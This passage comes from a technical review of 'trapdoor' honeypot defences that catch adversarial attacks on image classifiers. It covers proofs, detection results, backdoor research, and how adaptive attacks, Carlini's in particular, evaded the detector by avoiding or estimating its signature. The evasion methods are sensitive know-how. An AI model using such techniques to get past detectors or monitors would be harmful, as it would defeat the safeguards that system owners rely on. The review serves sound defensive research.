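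The final results give less reason to blame the number of trapdoors for lower detection. Shan and colleagues still write that the drop is more visible for faces. That was true in 2019, when detection on the face network fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points over the six attacks as they went from one trapdoor to all of them. In the final tables, the same change lowers detection by 0.8 points for faces, 0.4 for digits, 1.1 for traffic signs and about 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Between the two versions, they replaced a six-layer face network with ResNet-50, which has over 25 million parameters. The trapdoors may also have been stronger, because the final settings table lists a mask ratio of 0.2 for faces, where the text says 0.1. Either change could have helped, and no experiment varied the number of trapdoors while keeping everything else fixed.

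For networks with many classes, Shan and colleagues suggest two remedies that they did not test. The owner could search step by step for trapdoors that interfere with others and replace them, or develop a measure of interference and use it while planting the trapdoors. The first could be slow if every replacement meant retraining a large network. (Planting several trapdoors for one class is a separate idea, meant to counter attackers who try to avoid them.)

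ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would be a natural next test. It usually has 1,000 classes, fewer than the face dataset, so the number of trapdoors should not be the main obstacle. But its pictures vary far more than cropped faces do, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found their natural shortcuts in networks trained on it. Planted trapdoors would have to attract attacks more strongly than those shortcuts do. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers the trapdoor defence but describes only the original experiments on images, faces and traffic signs.

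## Why would an attacker's search end at the trapdoor?

The detector catches an attack only if the attack produces activations like those of the trapdoor, so the defence depends on the attacker's search ending near the trapdoor rather than at one of the network's remaining natural weaknesses. Shan and colleagues support the claim that it will end there with a picture of how the loss changes, two theorems, and a comparison of activations in networks with and without a trapdoor, which is the only direct test of the claim.

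### A valley in the loss

The attacker wants a low loss on the protected label $y_t$. This loss can be pictured as a landscape where each possible image is a location and its loss is the height. PGD and similar attacks start at or near the original image and move downhill. Shan and colleagues argue that trapdoor training creates a new valley by lowering the loss at $x + \Delta$ for many different images $x$, so there should be a low point near wherever the attacker starts. If the valley is wider and easier to reach than the natural weaknesses, most searches should end in it. Their paper illustrates this with a curve that has a large extra dip, but they drew the curve to show what they expect and did not measure it.

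A toy classifier shows how the valley could attract a search. Suppose an image has four pixels, the trapdoor brightens the fourth, and the score for $y_t$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Every weight is 1 before trapdoor training, which raises the fourth to 4. A PGD step changes every pixel by the same amount. If each pixel rises by 1, the score rises by $1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7$, and the fourth pixel accounts for 57% of the rise, compared with 25% before training. The perturbation is the same as before and doesn't resemble the trapdoor, but most of its effect now comes through the pixel that the trapdoor brightens.

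An attack that limits the straight-line size of the perturbation would instead change each pixel in proportion to its weight. It would change the fourth pixel four times as much as the others, so its perturbation would resemble the trapdoor. This may be why CW and Elastic Net, which penalise the overall size of the perturbation, were the attacks that reproduced obvious trapdoor patterns in the 2019 tests.

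In the toy classifier, a weak version of the trapdoor has a proportionally weak effect. This may not hold in a deep network, which matters because the limit $\varepsilon$ usually keeps attackers from reaching $x + \Delta$. Training makes the loss on $y_t$ high at $x$ and low at $x + \Delta$, but does not control it in between. If the loss stayed high until most of the pattern was present, the gradient at $x$ would not lead towards $x + \Delta$, and the search could go elsewhere.

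Networks seem to learn backdoors as simple shortcuts. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch from the input directly to the classifier of a CIFAR-10 network, then trained the whole network on poisoned data. For all five backdoor attacks they tried, the small branch was better than the main network early in training at giving triggered images the attacker's label, and worse at classifying clean images. However, this result concerns what a network learns easily, whereas an attacker searches over pixels with the weights fixed.

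### The two theorems

Shan and colleagues begin their formal analysis with two definitions. Here $F_\theta(x) = y_t$ means that the network classifies $x$ as $y_t$, and $A(x)$ is the adversarial example that an attack makes from $x$.

- A trapdoor $\Delta$ is $\mu$-effective if, for every $x$ that the network does not already assign to $y_t$, $\Pr(F_\theta(x + \Delta) = y_t) \ge 1 - \mu$.
- An attack $A$ is $\nu$-effective on such an $x$ if $\Pr(F_\theta(A(x)) = y_t) \ge 1 - \nu$.

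The probability $1 - \mu$ is best read as a share of images, so a trapdoor success rate of 97% corresponds to $\mu = 0.03$. The definitions do not specify what is random, but the proofs take probabilities over the choice of image. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so a probability of 0.97 means little for a single image.

Theorem 1 concerns a $\mu$-effective trapdoor and an attack whose activations satisfy

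$$\cos\big(g(A(x)),\, g(x + \Delta)\big) \ge \sigma, \qquad \sigma \text{ close to } 1$$

It concludes that the attack is also $\mu$-effective, meaning that if an adversarial example affects the network in nearly the same way as the trapdoor, it succeeds about as often.

Theorem 2 allows the attacker's images to differ from those the owner used to plant the trapdoor. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two collections assign to any one event. If this distance is at most $\rho$, and the condition on activations still holds, then

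$$\Pr(F_\theta(A(x)) = y_t) \ge 1 - (\mu + \rho)$$

With $\mu = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the attack succeeds on at least $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$ of the attacker's images. If the owner used only daytime photographs and 5% of the attacker's photographs show signs at night, $\rho$ is at least 0.05. If all of the attacker's photographs do, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The distance $\rho$ is very hard to estimate for real images, so 0.92 is an illustration of the formula, not a prediction of an experimental result.

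### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume that the adversarial example resembles the trapdoor and conclude that the attack succeeds. The defence depends on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. An attack could satisfy neither theorem's condition and still fool the network by exploiting a natural weakness.

Shan and colleagues concede that their analysis does not prove that an attacker will always follow the trapdoors. They turn to experiments, in which they report that attacks did so at least 94% of the time. That figure is a detection rate. It counts an attack as following the trapdoor if its similarity to the signature exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which 5% of harmless images also exceed.

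The proof of Theorem 1 also contains several steps that do not hold in general:

- It starts from the fact that the network assigns $x + \Delta$ to $y_t$, and infers that the main gradient at $x$ leads towards $x + \Delta$. This is close to the claim that trapdoors attract attacks, and it doesn't follow, because the answer at one point does not determine the slope at another.
- It treats a cosine near 1 as proof that the two sets of activations are nearly equal, so that $g(A(x)) = g(x + \Delta) + \gamma$ with a small $\gamma$. But cosine similarity ignores length, and activations half as strong as the trapdoor's can have a cosine of exactly 1.
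- It assumes that $\gamma$ does not depend on $x$, so that $\gamma$ disappears when the proof takes derivatives. In practice the gap between the two sets of activations would vary from image to image.
- It replaces one quantity with an approximately equal one inside a probability, yet ends with the exact bound $1 - \mu$. If many images lie close to the cut-off, a small change in the quantity could change the probability a great deal.

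The conclusion is plausible even without the proof, because the final layer receives only $g(x)$, so two inputs with identical activations must get the same answer. If the activations are only similar, the theorem needs a further condition on how clearly $y_t$ beats the other classes. In the earlier two-class example, the first neuron gives the score for "stop" and the other two add up to the score for the speed limit. If a trapdoored stop sign has activations (5, 2, 4), the speed limit wins by 6 to 5. An attacked copy with activations (5, 2, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to it, but "stop" wins by 5 to 4, so the attack fails.

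Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1 because, by definition, switching to the attacker's images can change the probability of any event by at most $\rho$.

Measured similarities can also be far from the theorems' condition. In the 2019 face network with one protected class, the average similarity between adversarial images and the signature was 0.44, well below 1. However, the theorems compare each adversarial image with the trapdoored copy of the same picture, which might give a higher value.

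### Comparing networks with and without a trapdoor

In the most direct test, Shan and colleagues used the traffic-sign data to compare a network containing a single trapdoor with one containing none. They ran the six attacks on both and computed the cosine similarity between each adversarial image's activations and those of trapdoored images. In the trapdoored network, the similarities were clearly higher for all six attacks than for harmless images. In the ordinary network, there was no clear difference between adversarial and harmless images. The paper plots the distributions of these similarities but gives no figures for them in the text. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 and the face data gave consistent results.

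This is good evidence that planting a trapdoor changes the activations that attacks produce. If attacks on $y_t$ resembled trapdoored images regardless of how the network was trained, the ordinary network would have shown the same gap.

The gap in the trapdoored network could come partly from the class $y_t$ rather than from the trapdoor itself. That network assigns both the trapdoored images and the successful adversarial images to $y_t$, so the two groups should share some activations for that reason alone. In the ordinary network, the faint square presumably leaves most classifications unchanged, so trapdoored images have no special connection to $y_t$.

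Comparing the attacks with genuine members of $y_t$ would be a better test. The all-label detector does something close to this and still caught at least 94% of attacks, so the shared class cannot explain the whole effect. It may explain a good part of it, because the gap between attacks and harmless images in the 2019 face network shrank by more than half when every class was protected.

### Attacks on other backdoored networks

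Other researchers have found a similar effect without trying to build a honeypot. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with and without a backdoor. In the clean network, the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the classes, which would give each of the nine wrong classes about 11%. In networks with a backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples ended in the backdoor's class, whichever of the ten classes that was. Mu and colleagues saw the same pattern with other kinds of trigger and on traffic signs. An overlapping team, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), extended the finding to ImageNet in a follow-up paper, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*.

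These attacks could have ended in any wrong class, so the result shows that a backdoor can attract a search that isn't aimed at the backdoor's class. This makes it more likely that trapdoors would catch some untargeted attacks, which Shan and colleagues did not test. But up to 60% of the adversarial examples ended in other classes, and those that ended in the backdoor's class did not necessarily use the backdoor.

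Mu and colleagues therefore also measured the straight-line distance between the last convolutional layer's activations for adversarial and triggered images, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The distance was 29% to 67% smaller for adversarial examples made on a backdoored network than for those made on a clean one, depending on the kind of backdoor. The largest reduction, from 48.1 to 15.9, was for WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Here too, the shared class could explain some of the similarity. Mu and colleagues speculate that attacks activate "backdoor neurons", which respond to the trigger.

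They also prove a theorem, and unlike those of Shan and colleagues, it concerns where the search goes. It covers a linear classifier that separates the clean training images perfectly, with a margin $d$ between classes. The trigger is a fixed pattern $P$ added to $N$ training images, there are $K$ classes, and the attacker's perturbation is $r$. If $r_P$ is the part of $r$ that lies along $P$, then

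$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{a N |P|^2}{\sqrt{a^2 N^2 |P|^4 + \left(N |P|^2 + b\right)^2}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{2} - 1, \quad b = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{d} + K}$$

The term $b$ is always less than $\sqrt{2}$, so it has little effect when there are many triggered images. The right-hand side then approaches its maximum, $a / \sqrt{a^2 + 1} \approx 0.38$. This bound allows an angle of up to 67.5° between the perturbation and the trigger, so it guarantees much less than Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the two are very similar. Still, 0.38 is far above chance, since a random direction in an image with 3,072 values would typically give about 0.02. The theorem therefore supports a real pull towards the trigger in linear classifiers, but does not establish how strong the pull is in deep ones.

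In a further experiment, Mu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples activate the backdoor. They made adversarial examples on a backdoored network, labelled them correctly, and trained the network further on them and then on clean images. If the examples activate the backdoor, this training should break the link between the trigger and its class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a BadNets trigger worked on 99.9% of images before the treatment and 1.7% afterwards. After further training on clean images alone, it still worked on 99.3%. The difference was smaller in other cases, and on CIFAR-10 training on clean images alone cut the success rate of the same kind of trigger to 6.5%. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) also removes backdoors with adversarial examples, choosing ones that fool both the backdoored network and the repaired version. These results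 are harder to explain by the shared class, because the training changed what the trigger did.

An adversarial example can activate a backdoor without visibly containing the trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out that a triggered image is itself an adversarial example, but other adversarial examples on the same network need not contain the backdoor. Because ordinary networks have noisy gradients, the researchers smoothed the classifier by adding random noise to its input, removing the noise with a second network, and taking the most common answer. Large perturbations computed on the smoothed classifier often contained patches with the trigger's colours. When the researchers cut out these patches, or made new ones in the same colours, the patches worked as triggers on other images, sometimes better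 than the original.

A backdoor that responds to many patterns is better described as a wide valley than as a single low point. This is useful for a trapdoor only if the alternative patterns also produce activations close to the signature. Otherwise the owner would have planted a weakness that the detector only partly covers.

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which Shan and colleagues used in all four tasks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies linking adversarial examples to backdoors had the same limitation. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, split the image into patches and let information pass between them. For 33 backdoored transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference $g(x + \Delta) - g(x)$, where $\Delta$ is now an attacker's trigger and $g$ gives the activations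 of an intermediate layer. Adding this average to the activations of clean images caused 93.7% of them to be classified as the backdoor's class. Removing its direction from the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and barely affected accuracy on clean images. An owner could therefore probably record a useful signature in a transformer, but these results do not show that attacks on the transformer would match it.

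### Trapdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that backdoors are, in general, the same kind of thing as the patterns a network learns from ordinary data. If so, it is harder to explain why an attacker's search would prefer a backdoor. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the modified dataset were more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat if a hat appeared in it. The unmodified dataset also contains a trigger, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball". Without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell which of these patterns is a backdoor and which is a natural feature.

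The owner can still recognise a trapdoor, because the owner planted it and has its signature. But the trapdoor will attract an attacker's search only if it is stronger than the natural features of the same kind.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a backdoor is the strongest feature in its training set. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more image with that feature to the training set changes a network's output on such images. To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for most of their eight backdoor settings and checked how well the backdoor's estimated strength identified the poisoned images. The AUC was at least 0.97 in seven settings but only 0.61 in the eighth, where each half already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When they used 30% subsets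 instead of halves in that setting, the AUC rose to 0.99.

The seven successes make it plausible that a planted pattern can outweigh natural ones. But strength here means the effect of extra training images, while an attacker's search depends on the slope of the loss around a particular picture. The failed setting shows that the two can differ widely, because another example of a backdoor adds nothing once a network has learned it thoroughly. The same could happen with trapdoors, since owners plant them with many copies.

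Attackers can also use natural features. The features of a tennis ball, for example, can lead a search to the tennis ball class without a trapdoor, and the owner has no signature for them. Attackers who knew about trapdoors later found misclassified inputs that did not resemble the trapdoor.

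## How well do trapdoors work against attackers who ignore them or try to remove them?

Attackers who do not know about trapdoors should be the easiest to catch. Shan and colleagues tested these attackers first, then tested attackers who knew of the defence and tried to remove the trapdoor or use another network to get around it. The results, from 2020, come from small networks and do not measure resistance to adaptive attacks that search for a way past the detector. Such attacks soon broke the basic defence.

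### One protected class

Shan and colleagues protected one class at a time with the 6×6 square, ran the six attacks against it, and averaged the detection rates over all the classes. For the face data they used a random 100 of the 1,283 people. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught these shares of the adversarial examples:

| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
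| CW | 95.0% | 96.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Elastic Net | 96.7% | 100% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BPDA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPSA | 100% | 93.8% | 100% | 96.8% |
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 97.0% |

The lowest rate is 93.8%, and 14 of the 24 are 100%. At a 2% false positive rate, detection stays above 89%, and the AUC is above 0.98 throughout.

The six attacks are less varied than they look. BPDA builds on PGD and should behave much like it here, because a trapdoored network has no layer that blocks the gradient. The perfect scores for both are therefore probably little more evidence than a perfect score for one.

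At least one outside team has confirmed that trapdoors can expose a simple attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, ran FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network that Shan and colleagues had trained. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack cut the network's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector told altered images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.994. FGSM was the simplest of the six attacks the team ran, and served only as a baseline before the stronger ones.

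### Comparison with earlier detectors

Shan and colleagues compared trapdoors for every class with three older detectors, using the published code for each:

- Feature squeezing smooths the image and flags it if the network's outputs for the original and the smoothed version differ too much.
- MagNet has one part that flags suspicious images and another that tries to turn them back into harmless ones.
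- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates in how many independent directions the activations around an input vary, a number that often differs between harmless and adversarial inputs.

The averages below are recalculated from the results for the six attacks.

| Detector | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face | Lowest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 97% | 80% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
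| MagNet | 94% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 82% |
| LID | 92% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| Trapdoors | 98% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 94% |

The paper reports an average of 90% for feature squeezing on traffic signs, but the six values (100, 99, 71, 73, 94 and 45) average 80%. The text also puts LID's detection rate at 72% or higher against every attack, although the table includes a rate of 67%.

Trapdoors have the highest average detection rate on every dataset, but the next-best detector is only one to five percentage points behind. Their clearer advantage is consistency across attacks. Feature squeezing beat trapdoors against CW and Elastic Net on all four datasets, yet it caught only a third of the FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. MagNet came closest overall, partly because its thresholds allowed more false positives. Its false positive rate was 5.7% on MNIST, 7.4% on CIFAR-10 and 7.9% on faces, compared with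 5% for the other detectors.

The older detectors' scores also depend heavily on the test. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reports average detection rates of 75% for feature squeezing, 68% for LID and 24% for MagNet against four attacks without access to the network's internals. MagNet's false positive rate in those tests was only 0.49%, which accounts for some of the gap between 24% and the 93% to 95% that Shan and colleagues measured. So a lead of a few points over MagNet, in a single comparison run by the inventors of trapdoors, is weak evidence that trapdoors are better.

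The results for high-confidence attacks separate trapdoors from LID much more sharply. The CW attack has a confidence setting, which fixes how far the target class must lead the other classes before the attacker is satisfied. When Shan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four datasets. They report that trapdoors caught 97% to 100% of attacks at settings from 0 to 100, and all of them above 80. (The lower figure doesn't quite fit their own tables, where detection of CW at the default setting of 0 is as low as 94%.)

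They suggest that a high-confidence search is less likely to get stuck at a minor low point in the loss and more likely to follow the trapdoor's shortcut. The earlier example with three neurons, a signature of (2, 3, 6) and a threshold of 0.80 shows another way that confidence could help the detector. Suppose an attack on a clean stop sign, with activations (4, 3, 0), raises only the third neuron, which reacts to the trapdoor. Raising it to 2 makes the speed limit beat "stop" by 5 to 4, but the similarity to the signature is only 0.77, so the detector misses the attack. Raising it to 6 widens the lead to 9 against 4 and increases the similarity to 0.97, which is above the threshold. An attacker who wants a safer margin therefore has to activate the trapdoor neuron more strongly, at least when the shortcut is the only route.

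### What the false alarms mean in practice

Even at these detection rates, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector that catches 94% of them with a 5% false positive rate raises 94 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is correct.

A stricter threshold helps, but not enough. At a false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate with every class protected was 88.3%, which would give about 88 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, or one real alarm in 24. For half of the alarms to be real at 94% detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Shan and colleagues list no detection rates for thresholds that strict. Their 5% rate is a common choice in this literature, as Bryniarski and colleagues note, and they leave it to each defender to decide what is acceptable.

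At a 5% false-positive rate, a face-recognition gate used by 10,000 people a day would stop about 500 of them. A second photo may not help if something about the person's face or the lighting caused the first alarm. Discarding one genuine road sign in 20 would be a worse problem for a car, unless the detector accepts the same sign in a later frame.

An online service could count alarms per account, which would be a much better signal of an attack than any single alarm. At 94% detection, someone who submits 20 adversarial images would set off about 19 alarms, while an honest user who submits 20 pictures would set off one on average. This works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly over honest users, and nobody has shown that for trapdoors.

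The false positive rate may also be higher in use than in the laboratory if real traffic differs from the inputs used to set $\tau$. *HoneyRoute* (2026) describes a honeypot defence for language models that diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model. It triggered on 38.7% of 300 harmless requests from a production service, partly because long requests full of instructions scored like attacks. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share of harmless requests with a suspicious score from 22.3% to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 88% to 65%. These numbers don't apply to trapdoors, which use a different detector, but trapdoor thresholds should probably also be set on the traffic the system actually receives.

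### Pruning and scanning

An attacker who knows that a network contains a trapdoor can try to make a copy without the trapdoor, find adversarial examples on the copy, and hope that they also fool the protected network.

Shan and colleagues first tried neuron pruning, which removes backdoors by deleting neurons the network seems not to need. When they pruned networks with one protected class on all four datasets, accuracy on clean images dropped by more than 32%. Fewer than 4.7% of the attacks made on the pruned networks worked on the originals, because pruning had changed the networks too much. An attacker who knew the trapdoor could instead delete only the neurons that respond to it, which should do less damage, but they did not report testing this.

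An attacker can also scan for the trapdoor. For each class, the best-known scanner, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of every kind to that class. An unusually small pattern is enough for a class with a backdoor, so that class stands out unless many others have backdoors too. "Neural Cleanse: Identifying and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks" puts the limit at 36% of the classes, or about 15 of the 43 traffic signs. When Shan and colleagues scanned their networks with every class protected, Neural Cleanse found none of the trapdoors.

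This protection depends on which scanner the attacker uses and on having many trapdoors. *PoisHygiene* (2020) confirms Neural Cleanse's weakness on the same traffic-sign data, where it found nothing once 12 or more classes had backdoors. But the paper's own scanner detected far more of the backdoors, without false alarms. A face-recognition gate with trapdoors for only 20 of 1,283 people is well below the 36% limit, and Shan and colleagues report no scans of networks with one or a few trapdoors.

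### Copying the network through queries

An attacker without the weights can send the protected network many synthetic images, record its answers, and train a substitute on them. Shan and colleagues did this with traffic-sign networks that had one protected class. The substitute inherited the trapdoor. When they ran the six attacks on it and submitted the resulting images to the original network, the detector caught more than 95% of them at a false positive rate of 5%.

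They argue that the attacker cannot easily keep the substitute from learning the trapdoor. A substitute produces transferable attacks only if it closely imitates the original near the boundaries between classes, and training it on the queries needed for that can teach it the trapdoor too. This is plausible, but they tested only one way of building a substitute, on one dataset. They also do not report how often the attacks fooled the original network, so it is unclear how dangerous the substitute would have been without the detector.

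### Attacks from a network without the trapdoor

An oracle attacker, who knows the trapdoor exactly, can make the network unlearn it. When Shan and colleagues applied existing unlearning methods to networks with one protected class, the trapdoor's success rate fell from 99% to about 2%. The detector then flagged only 7.42% of attacks made on the cleaned traffic-sign network, slightly more than the 5% of harmless images it flags.

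The attacks instead failed because they rarely fooled the protected network. This was also true when the attacker had the network from before the owner planted the trapdoor. For each case, the table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks, where success means that the protected network assigned the input to the attacker's chosen class.

| Attacks made on | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
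|---|---|---|---|
| Network after unlearning | 0–4.7% | 0–6.7% | 0–4.1% |
| Original clean network | 0–3.0% | 0–2.8% | 0–2.1% |

(The text speaks of four networks, but the paper's tables leave out MNIST.)

A 5% success rate may still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since one attempt in 20 succeeds on average. If the detector flags 7.42% of attempts, those 20 attempts set off one or two alarms, about as many as an honest user would, so counting alarms per account would not expose the attacker. However, successful attempts may be easier to detect than failed ones, and Shan and colleagues give no separate figure for them. Low transfer is a stronger protection when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) argues that someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition would not accept even a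 20% risk of failure.

Shan and colleagues were surprised by how poorly attacks built on a trapdoor-free network transferred to the trapdoored one. They hypothesise that having to learn trapdoored images in addition to normal ones changes a network enough to prevent transfer. They conclude that such attacks will fail however well the attacker removes the trapdoor.

That conclusion is too strong, because targeted attacks seldom transfer between ordinary networks either. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made targeted examples on each of five ImageNet networks without trapdoors and tested them on the other four. Only between 0% and 4% of the examples were classified as the chosen class, even though the perturbations averaged about 23 brightness levels, far more than Shan and colleagues allowed.

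Other evidence suggests that the trapdoor makes some difference. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, made adversarial examples on one, and tried them on the other 100. On average, 23% of the examples produced the same wrong class. In tests by Shan and colleagues, at most 2.8% transferred from clean to trapdoored networks. However, Katzir and Elovici's experiment gave only 2% on handwritten digits, and they used a different attack and a different type of network, so the comparison is rough. A better test would run the six attacks between two clean networks trained on the same data, to measure how much transfer occurs without a trapdoor.

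Attackers can also raise the transfer rate by searching for examples that fool several networks at once. When Liu and colleagues did this with four of their networks, 11% to 46% of the examples reached the chosen class on the fifth, though with perturbations of about 30 levels. An attacker with the clean training data could train several clean networks and do the same, but Shan and colleagues used only one at a time.

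They also report transfer only for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, transfer much more often. Among the ImageNet networks, 61% to 95% of untargeted examples fooled a network they were not made for, and among the CIFAR-10 networks the average was 36%. Untargeted examples made on a clean network might therefore often fool a trapdoored one, and the 7.42% detection rate after unlearning suggests that the detector would miss most of them.

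## Do trapdoors hold against attackers who try to avoid them?

Attackers can search the protected network directly for adversarial examples that don't resemble the trapdoor, without removing the trapdoor or working on another network. Attacks of this kind defeated the basic defence in 2020, before the final paper came out. In 2021 another one defeated a version that Shan and colleagues had strengthened in response.

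### Asking for two things at once

An ordinary attack optimises only for the wrong class, so its search can end at the trapdoor. An attacker who knows how the detector works can look for an input that the network classifies as $y_t$ and for which $g(x)$ has low similarity to the signature $S$. The attacker can compute gradients for both conditions, so the methods that find ordinary adversarial examples can also be used to search for these.

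Some activations must meet both conditions, because a useful detector has to let through genuine members of the protected class. In the earlier three-neuron network, the signature is (2, 3, 6) and the threshold is 0.80. A clean stop sign has activations (4, 3, 0) and a similarity of 0.49. If the attacker alters the picture so that the activations become (1, 4, 0), the speed limit outscores the stop sign by 4 to 1, but the third neuron, which reacts to the trapdoor, stays inactive. The similarity is $14/(7\sqrt{17}) \approx 0.49$, about the same as before the attack, so the detector raises no alarm.

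Experiments are needed to determine whether changes within the limit $\varepsilon$ can produce such activations in a real network. The theorems do not prove that a successful attack must resemble the trapdoor, and the detection rates of 94% and more came from attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

### The 2020 break

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested an early implementation supplied by the inventors and kept to their limit of $\varepsilon = 8$ brightness levels per pixel. His first attempt combined the two requirements in the most obvious way and lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing. By his account, the inventors had claimed an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks, even when those could make changes 6.3 times larger.

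Shan and colleagues had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him. Such searches are easy to get wrong. If the search puts too much weight on avoiding the detector, it may produce an image that gets past it but that the network still classifies correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues later called this "perturbation waste", because the attacker has used up the permitted pixel changes on a requirement that the image already met. A defender who tests with such an attack can easily conclude from its failure that the defence is strong, when the search was at fault.

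Carlini's second attempt avoided most of this waste and brought the AUC down to 0.02. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacks. An AUC that low means that in 98 of 100 random pairs of one harmless and one adversarial image, the harmless image resembled the trapdoor more. Flagging unusually low similarities as well would probably not help for long, because an attacker who can push the similarity that far down could presumably stop in the range where most harmless images lie.

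The short paper does not name its dataset. It describes the goal as reaching a particular wrong class, but its formulas only push the image out of its true class, so the result could be for untargeted attacks, which are easier. These gaps no longer matter much because the 2021 test used targeted attacks and named its dataset.

Carlini broke the defence within two and a half hours of first looking at the code, and he published a recording of every keystroke. He thought the attack offered few lessons, since careful use of standard methods had been enough. Such failures were common at the time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had all tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

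### How much a secret signature helps

The basic threat model assumes that attackers have no access to the detector, so they should not know the signature $S$ or the threshold $\tau$. But an attacker who has the network and an estimate of $S$ can easily get a rough idea of $\tau$ by measuring how similar ordinary pictures are to that estimate, then aim for a similarity in that range.

The signature $S$ is hard to hide because the detector catches ordinary attacks by checking whether their activations resemble it. An attacker can therefore estimate $S$ by running ordinary attacks on a private copy of the network and averaging the activations they produce. A single attack may give a poor estimate, but averaging over many should remove much of what is specific to each picture, as it does when the owner records the signature. If the activations did not resemble $S$, the attacker would learn nothing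 from them, but the detector would not catch the attacks either.

Carlini reports that the defence also breaks when the attacker has to estimate the signature, but he gives no figures for this case. Shan and colleagues tested it and reached the same conclusion for the basic design. *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, by He, Zhu and colleagues, describes a separate attack that treats the trapdoor defence as a black box. Keeping the detector secret therefore seems to give the owner little protection, even if the secret never leaks.

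Carlini also argues, more generally, that the detector can never catch more than half of the attacks if an attacker can find two adversarial examples for the same picture, $x'$ and $x''$, whose activations are at right angles ($g(x') \cdot g(x'') = 0$), and submits one of them at random. His reason is that a signature that matches one cannot match the other.

As stated, this is too strong. For two sets of activations at right angles, geometry requires only that

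$$\cos^2\big(g(x'), S\big) + \cos^2\big(g(x''), S\big) \le 1$$

Both similarities can therefore reach $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ at the same time. The 50% cap holds if $\tau$ is at least 0.71, but a lower threshold could catch both examples. In the 2019 face networks, harmless images had an average similarity of 0.76 when all 1,283 people were protected. Only 5% of these images may exceed the threshold, and no similarity can exceed 1, so the threshold had to be about 0.75 or higher and the cap applies. With one person protected, the average was 0.06, so the threshold was probably well below 0.71.

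Even a low threshold does not protect a detector that uses a single signature against an attacker with more varied adversarial examples. If the examples' activations are all at right angles to each other, fewer than $1/\tau^2$ examples can exceed the threshold, however large the set. For $\tau = 0.3$, that is at most 11, so an attacker who had 100 such examples and picked one at random would evade the detector at least 89% of the time. Exact right angles are an idealisation, and Carlini does not show that trapdoored networks have such sets of examples. But his main result shows that they have many successful adversarial examples that do not resemble the signature, and those are enough to defeat the detector.

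### Random neurons and several trapdoors

Shan and colleagues learned about the break after their paper had been accepted. They worked with Carlini on two attacks, added the results to the final version, and tried two countermeasures. In one, the detector compares only a random sample of neurons with the signature, and the owner can keep changing the sample with almost no extra work. In the other, the owner plants several trapdoors for each class, so attackers have more signatures to avoid. They hoped the extra trapdoors would also remove some of the network's natural weaknesses.

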